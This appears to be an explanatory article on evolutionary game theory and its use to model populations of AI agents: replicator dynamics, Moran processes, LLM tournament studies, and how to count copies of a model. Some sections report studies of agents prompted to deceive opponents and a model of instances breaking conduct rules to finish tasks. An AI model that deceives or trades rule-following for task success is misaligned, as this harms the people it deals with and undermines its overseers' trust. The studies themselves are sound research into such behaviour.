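# Reproduction assumptions in evolutionary game models of AI agents

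## What evolutionary game models assume about reproduction

Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviors spread through a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight, and economists and sociologists later applied it to habits that people copy from one another. A strategy is a fixed rule for acting in a repeated encounter, and a payoff is what an individual gains by following it. The models calculate how the mix of strategies changes as those with higher payoffs multiply.

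Researchers now apply the same models to AI agents, meaning programs that use a trained model to carry out tasks and often deal with other such programs. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list selection pressures, including selection by the people who deploy and use agents, among seven risk factors, and suggest evolutionary game theory as one way to study them. But biologists chose the models' assumptions about reproduction with animals in mind. An animal is born once, resembles its parent and dies individually, whereas an AI agent may run as thousands of copies, change when its developer retrains it and disappear when the developer withdraws it. Only some of the models' predictions hold despite these differences, depending on which assumptions they use.

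### From births and deaths to the replicator equation

Take a population made up of several types, each with its own strategy. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals of type i, fᵢ the rate at which each of them produces offspring, and d the rate at which individuals die, the same for every type. Then the number of type i changes at the speed

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ(fᵢ − d).

Adding up all the types, the whole population N grows at the speed N(f̄ − d), where f̄ is the average birth rate. Evolution concerns the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N more than the number. The percentage growth of a ratio is the growth of the top minus the growth of the bottom, here (fᵢ − d) − (f̄ − d). The death rate cancels, which leaves

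dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

In the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Taylor and Jonker (1978) derived the equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*.

Suppose half the population has 3 offspring per unit of time and the other half has 1, for an average of 2. The share of the faster-reproducing type initially rises at 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 per unit of time. If both types have a death rate of 0.5, the population initially grows; at a death rate of 2 it holds steady, and at 3 it shrinks, but the shares change in the same way in all three cases. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show that, in general, adding the same quantity to every type's payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged.

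The cancellation works only if both types have the same death rate. Suppose the prolific type reproduces at rate 3 per head and dies at rate 3, while the other type reproduces at rate 1 and never dies. Their net growth rates are then 0 and 1, so the less prolific type takes over.

### Hawks and Doves

In a game, fᵢ depends on who else is around. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, wanted to know why snakes of many species wrestle their rivals without using their fangs. They simulated five fighting styles against each other and found that restrained fighters who retaliate can hold their own against all-out aggressors. The simpler textbook game, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), keeps two styles. Two animals contest a prize. A Hawk attacks and carries on until it is injured or the other backs down. A Dove retreats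 when attacked, and two Doves share the prize. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or of getting hurt. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, the average payoffs are:

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

(A birth rate can't be negative, but a baseline of, say, 2 births for everybody fixes that and cancels just as the death rate did.)

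Let x be the share of Hawks, and let animals meet at random. A Hawk then earns −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x on average, and a Dove earns 1 − x. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

At 10% Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.7 and a Dove earns 0.9, so Hawks spread. At 90%, a Hawk earns −0.7 and a Dove earns 0.1, so Hawks decline. The population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. In general, the stable share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, as long as the loss is larger. Everyone then earns 0.5, half of what they would earn in a population of only Doves, so stability in these models doesn't imply a good outcome for the group.

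Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish four cases for two-strategy games: one strategy always wins, the two coexist as in the Hawk-Dove game, each can resist the other once it is common, or their payoffs are equal and selection favors neither.

### Stability against newcomers

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, cannot be displaced by a small group using another. Maynard Smith and Price gave it an exact definition. Write E(J, I) for the payoff to strategy J against strategy I. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J,

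1. E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I), so that no newcomer does better against the residents than they do against each other; and
2. if those two payoffs are equal, E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the residents do better against the newcomer than it does against its own kind.

A rare newcomer almost always meets residents, so those encounters determine whether it spreads. Meetings between newcomers matter only if newcomers and residents do equally well against residents.

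Hawk and Dove both earn 0.5 against a resident that plays each half the time, so every newcomer ties with the resident on condition 1. If a newcomer plays Hawk with probability q, the resident's payoff against it exceeds the newcomer's payoff against another newcomer by 2(q − ½)², which is positive for any q other than ½. The even mix is therefore an ESS.

The procedure behind the definition is invasion analysis, which adds a small share of a new type to a population of an established type and checks whether that share grows. The result can depend heavily on the size of the initial share. In the stag hunt, one of the standard games in Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007), a player can catch a hare alone or try for a stag, which takes two. Suppose a hare is worth 1 and a stag is worth 4 to each of the two hunters. If a share x of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter expects 4x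 and a hare hunter always gets 1, so the two do equally well at x = ¼. Hunting hare is an ESS, so stag hunters who arrive in small numbers die out. But if they arrive all at once as 30% of the population, they take over. The threshold of ¼ is the invasion barrier, the share a new type must exceed before it can grow against an established one.

### Finite populations

The replicator equation treats the population as infinite, so chance does not affect the outcome. The standard model for finite populations is the Moran process, which keeps the population at N members. At each step, one member is chosen at random to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness (its expected contribution to the next generation). It produces one identical offspring, which replaces a member chosen at random, with every member equally likely to be replaced. Without mutation, one type eventually takes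 over the whole population, which biologists call fixation.

If all types are equally fit, a single mutant in a population of N reaches fixation with probability 1/N, because everyone eventually descends from one member of the current population and each member is equally likely to be that ancestor. Modellers use this probability as a baseline. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) states the convention that selection favours a strategy when its fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

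Traulsen and Hauert derive the general formula for a single mutant's probability of taking over by treating the number of mutants as a random walk. When the mutant's fitness is always r times the residents', the formula reduces to (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ), where N is the population size. A mutant with a 10% fitness advantage in a population of 100 therefore takes over with probability about 0.09, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant, and otherwise dies out.

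Hawks and Doves cannot coexist forever in a finite population, because chance eventually eliminates one of them. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the population size N, so the replicator equation remains a good approximation when N is large.

### The same equations without births

Evolutionary game models don't require offspring, so software's lack of them doesn't rule the models out. Taylor and Jonker allowed for individuals either to bear young who behave like their parents or to switch to whatever is doing well. In Sandholm's version, everybody carries an alarm clock that rings at random moments, at the same average rate for all. A ring can mean that the owner reconsiders and perhaps copies somebody else, or that the owner dies and is replaced by a copy of somebody else. The mathematics is the same in both cases. *Evolutionary games on graphs* likewise treats the Moran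 process as a kind of imitation, since at each step one member in effect gives up its strategy for another's.

*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives a short proof that one copying rule produces the replicator equation in a large population, apart from a change of speed. Under this rule, each individual plays one game, and then one individual compares its earnings with those of another picked at random. If the other earned more, the first copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

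This result depends on proportional copying. If the Hawk-Dove prize is lowered from 2 to 1, the replicator equation settles at a quarter Hawks. But if people copy anyone whose last game went better, however small the margin, the population settles at half Hawks, because a Hawk who meets a Dove always does better than any Dove and the rule ignores how much Hawks lose when they meet each other. *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (2014) examines the same problem in finite populations, comparing when a process driven by births and one driven by imitation give every mutant the same chance of fixation. The two processes agree only for some pairs of rules, such as fitness that rises exponentially with payoff and the "Fermi rule", under which the chance of copying is an S-shaped function of the payoff gap.

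So the lack of literal offspring doesn't rule the models out. What matters is who copies whom, and on what evidence.

### Six assumptions

The results so far rest on six assumptions about reproduction, and different results need different ones.

1. Offspring copy the parent. The first line of the derivation credits every birth to the parent's own type, so the replicator equation fails without this, and the dynamic meaning of an ESS goes with it. Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon (2017), in *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, make it an explicit choice. Their models have birth rates, death rates and an "offspring function" that sets the type of each newborn, with exact copying as the simplest case. If newborns took their types at random, a high payoff would have no lasting effect on a type's share. If a steady fraction of them differed from their parents, a modeller would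 need the replicator-mutator equation, which adds flows between types.

2. Mutation is rare and undirected. A mutation here is any change between a parent and its copy. The ESS conditions need rarity, because they concern newcomers in tiny numbers, and so does the fixation probability, which follows a lone mutant. *Increasing returns to scale* spells out the convenience: if mutations are rare enough, each mutant dies out or takes over before the next one appears, and the population never holds more than two types. Long-run forecasts also need mutation to have no preferred direction. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show how much hangs on this. Say a lone A is five times as likely to take over a population of Bs as a lone B is to take over the As. B still prevails in the long run if A parents produce B mutants more than five times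 as often as the reverse. Making all mutations rarer does not help, since only the ratio counts.

3. Individuals are separate. The N in 1/N is a count of individuals that reproduce and change one at a time. If a population of 100 consists of ten blocks whose members always change together, a neutral new block takes over with probability 1/10. The step from random copying to a smooth equation also needs a large number of independent events. Biologists have met the problem before: Doebeli and colleagues note that in some fungi and plants it is hard to say what the reproducing unit is.

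4. One clock governs everyone. Sandholm's alarm clocks all ring at the same average rate, and they ring at scattered moments. The dynamic stability of an ESS depends on the scattering. Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from degenerate cases, a population near an ESS returns to it when generations overlap. They then gave a three-strategy game in which this fails if the whole population turns over in step, because each generation overshoots the balance point and the population can spiral away from it. When types reproduce at different ages or on different schedules, modellers turn to age-structured growth models, which track the timing of births as well as their number.

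5. Payoff equals offspring. Maynard Smith and Price defined payoffs as contributions to reproductive success, so in their model the link holds by definition. Elsewhere somebody has to show it. Doebeli and colleagues complain that most game models simply posit a payoff matrix and never derive it from births and deaths. The ESS depends heavily on this assumption. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 2, give Doves an extra half unit of growth for some reason unrelated to the contest, and the stable share of Hawks drops from a half to a quarter. A milder failure does less harm: if growth depends on average payoff through any steadily rising function, the even mix stays where it is and only the speed of approach changes.

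6. Death does not single out types. This is what let d cancel, and it is built into the Moran process as random removal. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of cancer research, reports that most studies let selection act on births. In the same Hawk-Dove game, an extra death rate of 1 for Hawks is enough to eliminate them, whatever their starting share. A modeller can repair the replicator equation by defining fitness as births minus deaths, but that loses information about luck. A type with a birth rate of 1.1 and a death rate of 1.0 grows as fast on average as one with rates of 0.2 and 0.1. Starting from one individual, and with both rates constant, the first line dies out with probability 0.91 and the second with probability 0.5.

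Some models deliberately drop part of an assumption about reproduction. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* runs a Moran process on computer programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Offspring copy the parent's strategy but inherit none of its knowledge or history. When programs have memory, the modeler has to decide whether a copy includes it.

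### How an AI agent comes to exist

An AI agent is built on a model, which a developer trains on large amounts of data. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that define the model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. Hammond and colleagues call it a fundamental fact about AI systems that a developer can spread the enormous cost of training over millions of running copies.

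Each running copy of a model is an instance, with its own conversation or task. An instance starts when a user or a program requests one and usually ends when the task does. Thousands can run at once on identical weights and behave differently, because the weights are only part of what determines behaviour. A business that builds on a model normally adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before the user's first message. It may also add tools, such as a web browser or access to company files, and a memory that carries notes from one session to the next. A model together with its system prompt, tools and memory is an agent configuration, and two configurations with the same weights can follow opposite strategies in the same game.

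A developer can change a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples or toward new goals. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights and leaves the old file intact, so parent and descendant can run at the same time. Models or configurations linked by descent in this way form a lineage. Release is the decision to offer a version to users, and it can put a new type into very wide use within days. Retirement is the decision to stop offering or running a model. It ends every instance of that model on the developer's machines, however well each one was doing at its task. If the developer keeps the weights, it can bring the model back unchanged years later.

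## How recent studies apply these models to language-model agents

Since late 2024, several research groups have had language-model agents play the standard games, then used an evolutionary model to work out which kind of agent would spread. Most define a few types of agent by writing different instructions, let the types play one another, and record the payoffs. They then pick a reproduction rule and calculate how each type's share changes. The earliest study is the exception, because the models themselves took part in the inheritance.

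### Strategies passed on as advice

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, the agents met in new pairs, and one member of each pair decided how much to give the other. The recipient got double that amount, so the group did best if everyone gave, but each agent did best by keeping its units. After the last round, the six richest agents stayed and six newcomers replaced the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice into strategies of their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations in this way, five times for each model.

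Populations built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o became less generous, and those built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. However, two of the five Claude runs failed. Their first-generation agents gave away 44% and 47% of their holdings on average, compared with 50% or more in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, which would be a kind of invasion barrier for generosity, but five runs are too few to confirm it.

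The Claude agents may have become more generous without selection favouring generosity, because newcomers rewrote the advice they got. In the best run for each model, Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors who had advised them, and GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. This would be a transmission bias (Vallinder and Hughes call it a mutation bias), a systematic change between parents and offspring that happens without selection. Such a bias can have a large effect on its own. Suppose agents give 50% on average, and survivors are never more generous than the agents they outlast, so there is no selection for generosity. If newcomers give 4 percentage points more than their advisers, the average rises by 2 points a generation and reaches 68% in the tenth.

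There is also some sign of selection, which favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes write that separating the two causes would require comparing newcomers against a fixed background population, which they left to future work. To separate them, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a condition without selection. Hammond and colleagues cite the donor-game experiment as evidence that some models respond more than others to selection for cooperation, but the experiment's design does not support a claim that strong.

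### Tournaments with exact copying

Later studies mostly avoid this problem by making inheritance exact. They also use the same game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

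Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, filled most of their tournaments with 24 agents, two for each of twelve strategies. Ten strategies were classic ones written in code, and the other two were an OpenAI model and a Google model, which chose every move afresh. All the agents played one another, and after each round the match ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament. This happened in five phases, with a reproduction step between them. If a strategy has N copies and earns F points per move, and F̄ is the average of F over all the strategies present, its provisional number of copies in the next phase is

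N′ = N(F/F̄)².

To strengthen selection, Payne and Alloui-Cros squared the ratio of each strategy's score to the average, so a strategy that scores 20% above average grows by 44%. They then rounded each strategy's count to a whole number and brought the total back to 24 agents by removing copies of the lowest-scoring strategy or adding copies of the highest-scoring one.

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, retaliation rarely has time to work. In the tournament with that setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and was eliminated by the third phase. When the same two models played with a 25% chance, the population didn't change in five phases, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as remarkable stability. Some of that stability comes from the rounding, because a strategy with two copies keeps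 exactly two as long as its score is between about 13% below the average and 12% above it. Under the replicator equation, the shares would have changed slowly within that range. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so random variation in match length could account for some of the smaller changes.

The main tournaments have no mutation. One extra tournament reintroduces a randomly playing agent at every phase, but this agent is always the same kind, not a changed copy of an existing agent.

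### Attitudes in a Moran process

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) define an agent's type as its attitude, which is aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They asked a language model to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with each attitude, then turned the strategies into programs. For every match, an agent draws one of the 25 programs written for its attitude, so its copies inherit a set of possible behaviours.

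The population then goes through the Moran process. An agent's fitness is its total payoff from 1,000-round matches against every other agent. There is no mutation, so an attitude that disappears never returns, and each run ends when only one attitude is left.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied this protocol to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using three styles of prompt with each. He ran the process 500 times for every condition. Each population started with twelve agents, four of each attitude, so each attitude would win a third of the runs if attitude made no difference. Aggressive agents won between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. When he added noise by flipping 10% of moves, aggressive agents won more often in all twelve combinations of model and prompt.

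Zúñiga Bolívar's main result is that cooperative agents won the most runs in ten of the twelve combinations. The count was nine in the first version, before he found that two sets of strategies were incomplete. This count is less informative than the low numbers for aggression, because cooperative and neutral programs often play almost identically, so chance largely decides between them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the basic prompt, they finished four runs apart out of 500. The 500 runs also reuse the same 75 programs for each model and prompt, so they average out chance in the Moran process but not in which programs the model wrote. Although the study compares companies, each population contains strategies from a single model, so the study doesn't show whether one company's agents would displace another's.

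The numbers also depend on counting only game payoffs as fitness. With GPT-5.4 Mini and the basic prompt, an aggressive agent in the starting population averages about 1.06 points a round and a cooperative one 2.26. If cooperative and neutral agents count as one type, the Moran formula gives aggression about a 1% chance of taking over the population from a start of four agents in twelve, close to the 2% in the simulations. If every agent also earned 10 points a round from work unrelated to the game, that chance would rise to about 23%, because the agents' chances of being cloned would be much more similar. The extra 10 points would cancel out in the replicator equation.

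### The replicator equation on measured payoffs

Two studies use that equation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents submit programs that can read the opponent's program before choosing a move. Each agent ran on the same model, Kimi K2, and had one of three objectives: maximise its payoff, maximise it without deception or exploitation, or maximise it using deception where that helps. In each of ten runs, a pair of agents wrote and rewrote their programs ten times, seeing the opponent's previous program each time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a matrix of the average payoffs to calculate which objective would spread.

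In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive objectives are both stable, so which one wins depends on the starting mix. In the second game, the Coin Game, players move around a grid to collect coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The plain maximisers take over in this game from any starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma because rules like tit-for-tat are easy to write as programs, whereas the Coin Game also requires reasoning about space.

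The equation simplifies heredity. After the first round, only about 10% of programs were unrelated to the opponent's last one, so agents with the same objective developed different programs against different opponents. The calculation copies the objective and gives each pairing a single average payoff, but it doesn't specify whether a new copy would start with its parent's latest program or with none.

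Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used three personas on Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. The neutral persona has no instruction beyond the game. The deceptive one may mislead its opponent, and the benevolent one cares equally about both payoffs but defends itself against exploitation. Each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds with messages between the players and 15 without, and 10% of moves flipped at random. The average payoffs per round were:

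| | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Rows and columns follow the order in which the paper lists the population shares. The middle diagonal entry, 1.45, supports this. The deceptive persona defects most of the time, and two agents who always tried to defect would average 1.29 with these flips, which is closer to 1.45 than to the other diagonal entries. The paper doesn't label the matrix as coming from games with or without messages, but the matrix fits the games with messages. The benevolent persona earns the most in every column, so it wins from any starting mix that includes it.

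That agrees with the results for those games. To allow for chance, Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times and repeated the analysis on each resulting matrix. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resamples, and the deceptive persona died out. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86%, an all-deceptive one in 26% and an all-benevolent one in 21%. (These add up to more than 100% because one matrix can have several stable populations.)

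Starting from equal shares of the three types, the matrix gives neutral agents an average payoff of 1.91, deceptive agents 1.59 and benevolent agents 1.97, against a population average of 1.82. The benevolent share grows at first by ⅓ × 0.15 = 0.05 per unit of time, and the deceptive share shrinks by about 0.08. Once the deceptive agents are nearly gone, the competition between benevolent and neutral agents is very close. Against neutral opponents, a benevolent agent receives 2.34 and a neutral one 2.33, a difference that a small rate of mutation could cancel.

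The benevolent persona replaces the neutral one even though this lowers the average payoff, from 2.33 per head in an all-neutral population to 1.90 in an all-benevolent one. Taken at face value, the payoffs for these two personas have the same ordering as a prisoner's dilemma, with the benevolent persona as the defector. Even with messages, benevolent agents chose to cooperate in only about a third of rounds, and the classic strategy that best matched their play was a harsh version of tit-for-tat, which does poorly when one move in ten is an accident.

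The advantage over deceivers doesn't hold in every game. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which agents either harvest a shared resource or clean up so that it keeps growing. When agents could send messages, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 a round, while each benevolent agent earned 1.38. Agents in mixed groups of neutral and benevolent agents earned a little over 2 each.

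### If agents reproduced that way

In none of these experiments did a high score lead a developer or user to deploy more copies of an agent. The researchers measured how the types play and supplied the reproduction themselves, with these assumptions:

| | What a copy inherits | Mutation | Time | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice from survivors | Newcomers rewrite the advice | Ten generations in step | Final wealth; top half survives |
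| Payne and Alloui-Cros | The whole strategy, or the model and its prompt | None, except random players in one tournament | Five phases in step | Squared relative score |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | The attitude | None | One replacement at a time | Total payoff |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The objective | None | Continuous | Average payoff |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | The persona | None | Continuous | Average payoff |

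The results show which type would win if agents reproduced in the assumed way. In the three-persona matrix, changing that assumption can change the winner even though the payoffs stay the same. Suppose a developer tries each persona in a population of its own and then gives the best-scoring one to every agent. The developer would compare scores of 2.33, 1.45 and 1.90, and choose neutral.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares the measured play of five language models with calculations from an evolutionary model of a finite population. As the payoffs grew, the language models taken together cooperated more, while the evolutionary model moved toward defection. The paper treats this difference as descriptive, because the evolutionary model represents selection among rules and the language models were fixed.

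Tirapongprasert and colleagues say the natural next step is to study personas that emerge through selection, without prompting. Hammond and colleagues call for more basic theoretical work to establish which concepts of evolutionary game theory matter most for AI systems and which need adapting to the special features of artificial agents. Among these concepts, they highlight the intensity of selection, which for AI agents would include how quickly users adopt or discard them and how quickly developers replace them. They note that researchers can measure it, but that the result usually holds only for one population and one setting.

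The best defence of the method is that it maps incentives rather than making forecasts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users copying one another's choice of assistant and describes its analysis as "structural rather than predictive". The analysis identifies the mixes of agents toward which imitation pushes a population, but not how fast a real population would get there. A system designer can use these results to see where cooperation needs extra support.

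This is a reasonable use of the models, but the reproduction rule affects the final mix of types as well as how quickly the population reaches it, so some findings are more reliable than others. In the three-persona matrix, the deceptive persona scores lower than the other two against every opponent. In a large population it will disappear under any rule that makes higher-scoring types grow faster, provided copies keep their persona. Whether benevolent agents then displace neutral ones depends on a difference of 0.01 points, estimated from 15 games per pairing.

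## What to count when one model runs as many copies

Every model so far tracks a share of individuals. With animals, the individual is obvious because the same animal competes for the prize, gains or loses from the contest, and leaves offspring. With AI agents, the unit varies, since an instance plays the game, a customer may copy a whole configuration, and a developer replaces a set of weights.

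*The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, compares a model running as many copies to an aspen clone in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. The clone can be counted as 47,000 trees, since one can be felled while the rest stand, or as a single organism. The essay's candidates for the individual AI include a single conversation, all the conversations running on the same weights, and a model family, which keeps its name and character while its developer updates it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that copying is ambiguous too, since a copy may include only the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. They are concerned with legal liability and would group AIs by shared goals, because a penalty deters only if it reaches the agent whose goals led to the harm. An evolutionary model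 must specify which things interact, and which multiply or disappear together.

### The share depends on the unit

Suppose 1,000 instances play the stag hunt described earlier, in which hunting stag spreads once more than a quarter of the population does it. One model family has one set of weights and one configuration, runs as 600 instances, and hunts stag. Another has four sets of weights and nine configurations, runs as 400 instances, and hunts hare.

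| Unit counted | Hunting stag | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Agent configurations | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Sets of weights | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Model families | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Stag hunting is above the invasion barrier on two of these counts and below it on the other two. To work out payoffs, a modeller should count instances if they all play equally often, and encounters if they don't, because a stag hunter's earnings depend on the chance that its next partner hunts stag. But many instances can change strategy at once. If each hare-hunting configuration belongs to a different firm with about 44 instances, one firm that copies the stag hunters raises the share of instances hunting stag from 60% to 64% in a single step.

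Real usage figures differ in the same way. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) measured the adoption of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In February 2026, 69% of new fine-tuned models and other adaptations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, were based on Alibaba's Qwen family and 11% on Meta's Llama family. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, DeepSeek led in January 2026 with 31.1% of the text processed, followed by Xiaomi with 27.2%, while Llama had none. The OpenRouter data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so they undercount a family whose use is spread over many small models. Downloads are a poor substitute for a count of instances, since a company can download a file once and run it on thousands of machines, while automated tests download the same file repeatedly. Lambert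 and Brand find that the measures agree on the broad trend, a shift from American to Chinese models. But the measures differ on which family is most common, which matters because an evolutionary model starts from the share of each type.

### Copies share their luck

In 2011, Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model in which a single event determines whether many individuals reproduce. Each member of a lineage chooses between two actions. The state of the world, which is the same for everyone, favours the first action with probability p and the second otherwise. Those who chose the favoured action leave m copies each, and the others leave none.

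If a share f of the lineage takes the first action, the lineage multiplies by mf when the state favours that action and by m(1 − f) when it doesn't. Growth over many generations is a product of such factors, so the long-run rate is the average of their logarithms:

I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The slope of this function is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero at f = p, so the lineage grows fastest if it takes each action as often as the world favours it. This is called probability matching, after a habit people show in experiments. *To maximize or randomize* describes how people tend to guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the likelier one.

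With m = 2 and p = 0.7, four possible lineages do as follows:

| Share taking the likelier action | Growth factor, good state | Growth factor, bad state | Average factor | Long-run log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | −∞ |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.32 | −0.07 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A replicator equation built on average payoffs would favor the top row. The average of 1.4 is correct, but it comes from rare, enormous successes. The lineage that always takes the likelier action has a 2.8% chance of growing 1,024-fold over ten generations and otherwise goes extinct. The 70/30 lineage grows about 2.3-fold over ten generations with the typical seven good states and three bad ones. Even the 90/10 lineage shrinks in the long run.

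If the payoffs and odds stayed the same but each copy faced its own state, independently of the others, a lineage that always takes the likelier action (the top row) would grow fastest. In a large lineage of this kind, about 70% of the copies would succeed in every generation, so the lineage would grow steadily by a factor of 1.4 per generation, against 1.16 for the 70/30 mix.

Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) conclude in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* that individuals exposed to the same risk look like a group that selection favours or eliminates as a whole, even if each acts alone and none acts for the others' sake. On this view, the boundary of a unit depends on which individuals succeed or fail on the same event.

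Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use the same growth rate to compare how fast different kinds of evolution adapt. The growth that a lineage loses by choosing some f other than p is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

which information theorists know as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the 90/10 lineage this comes to 0.15 per generation, enough to leave it about twenty times smaller than the 70/30 lineage after twenty generations.

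### The model applied to deployed instances

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines a lineage as either all the running copies of a model family or one agent configuration as it passes from version to version. Each instance faces a conflict between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, such as when an assistant has to decide whether to send somebody a confidential document. The environment rewards completing the task in some generations and following the rule in others, but within a generation it rewards the same choice for every instance.

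If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, an instance that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 68% for one that follows the 80/20 mix. But a lineage of such instances disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. A test environment that scores only task completion rewards the task every time (p = 1), so selection there favours the lineage that always completes the task. Brennan and colleagues describe the mix as a hedge against copies failing together because they share one judgment.

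How far this applies to real deployments depends on how much of the risk is common to all instances. Some risks, such as a platform changing its rules, affect every instance, while others, such as a customer disliking an answer, affect only one. Brennan and colleagues calculate the best share for the task action in the cases in between. At p = 0.8, it rises from 80% when the state is always common to all instances to 88% when it is common half the time, and to 97% when it is common a tenth of the time.

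Matching also depends on failure leaving no copies. In the example with p = 0.7, if instances that take the likelier action in a bad state still leave 30% of the usual number of copies, always taking the likelier action is again the best policy. The model's infinite penalty for extinction fits software less well than animal populations, because a developer who keeps the weights can restart a lineage that has lost every running instance.

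A mix can be harmful if one violation ends the whole deployment, such as when a regulator halts it, because the instances that obeyed the rule are stopped too. If each of 1,000 instances has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the rule, the chance that none of them does is only 37%. Brennan and colleagues calculate how soon a violation is likely for an agent that learns by counting which action its environment has rewarded. Suppose the agent has met a situation 100 times, with people rewarding it for following the rule each time, and then trains in an environment that rewards only the task. A single instance will more likely than not have broken the rule by the twelfth round. With more instances, that time is divided by roughly the square root of their number, so with four instances the first violation is more likely than not by about the sixth round.

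The paper supports its account of learning with experiments on small neural networks. Whether deployed language models behave this way is an open question, as the paper acknowledges. The definition of a lineage is also looser than the mathematics, because hedging requires many copies acting at the same moment. The instances of a model family meet that requirement, but a configuration whose versions replace one another does not.

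### How much luck copies share

Researchers have measured something close to shared luck while studying whether several language models give better answers than one. If n answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth 1.10 independent ones. By the same formula, a million would also be worth 1.10.

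Errors are less correlated between different models than between copies of one model, but the correlation is still high, at 0.591 in that study. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models grade the same items and found that they were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

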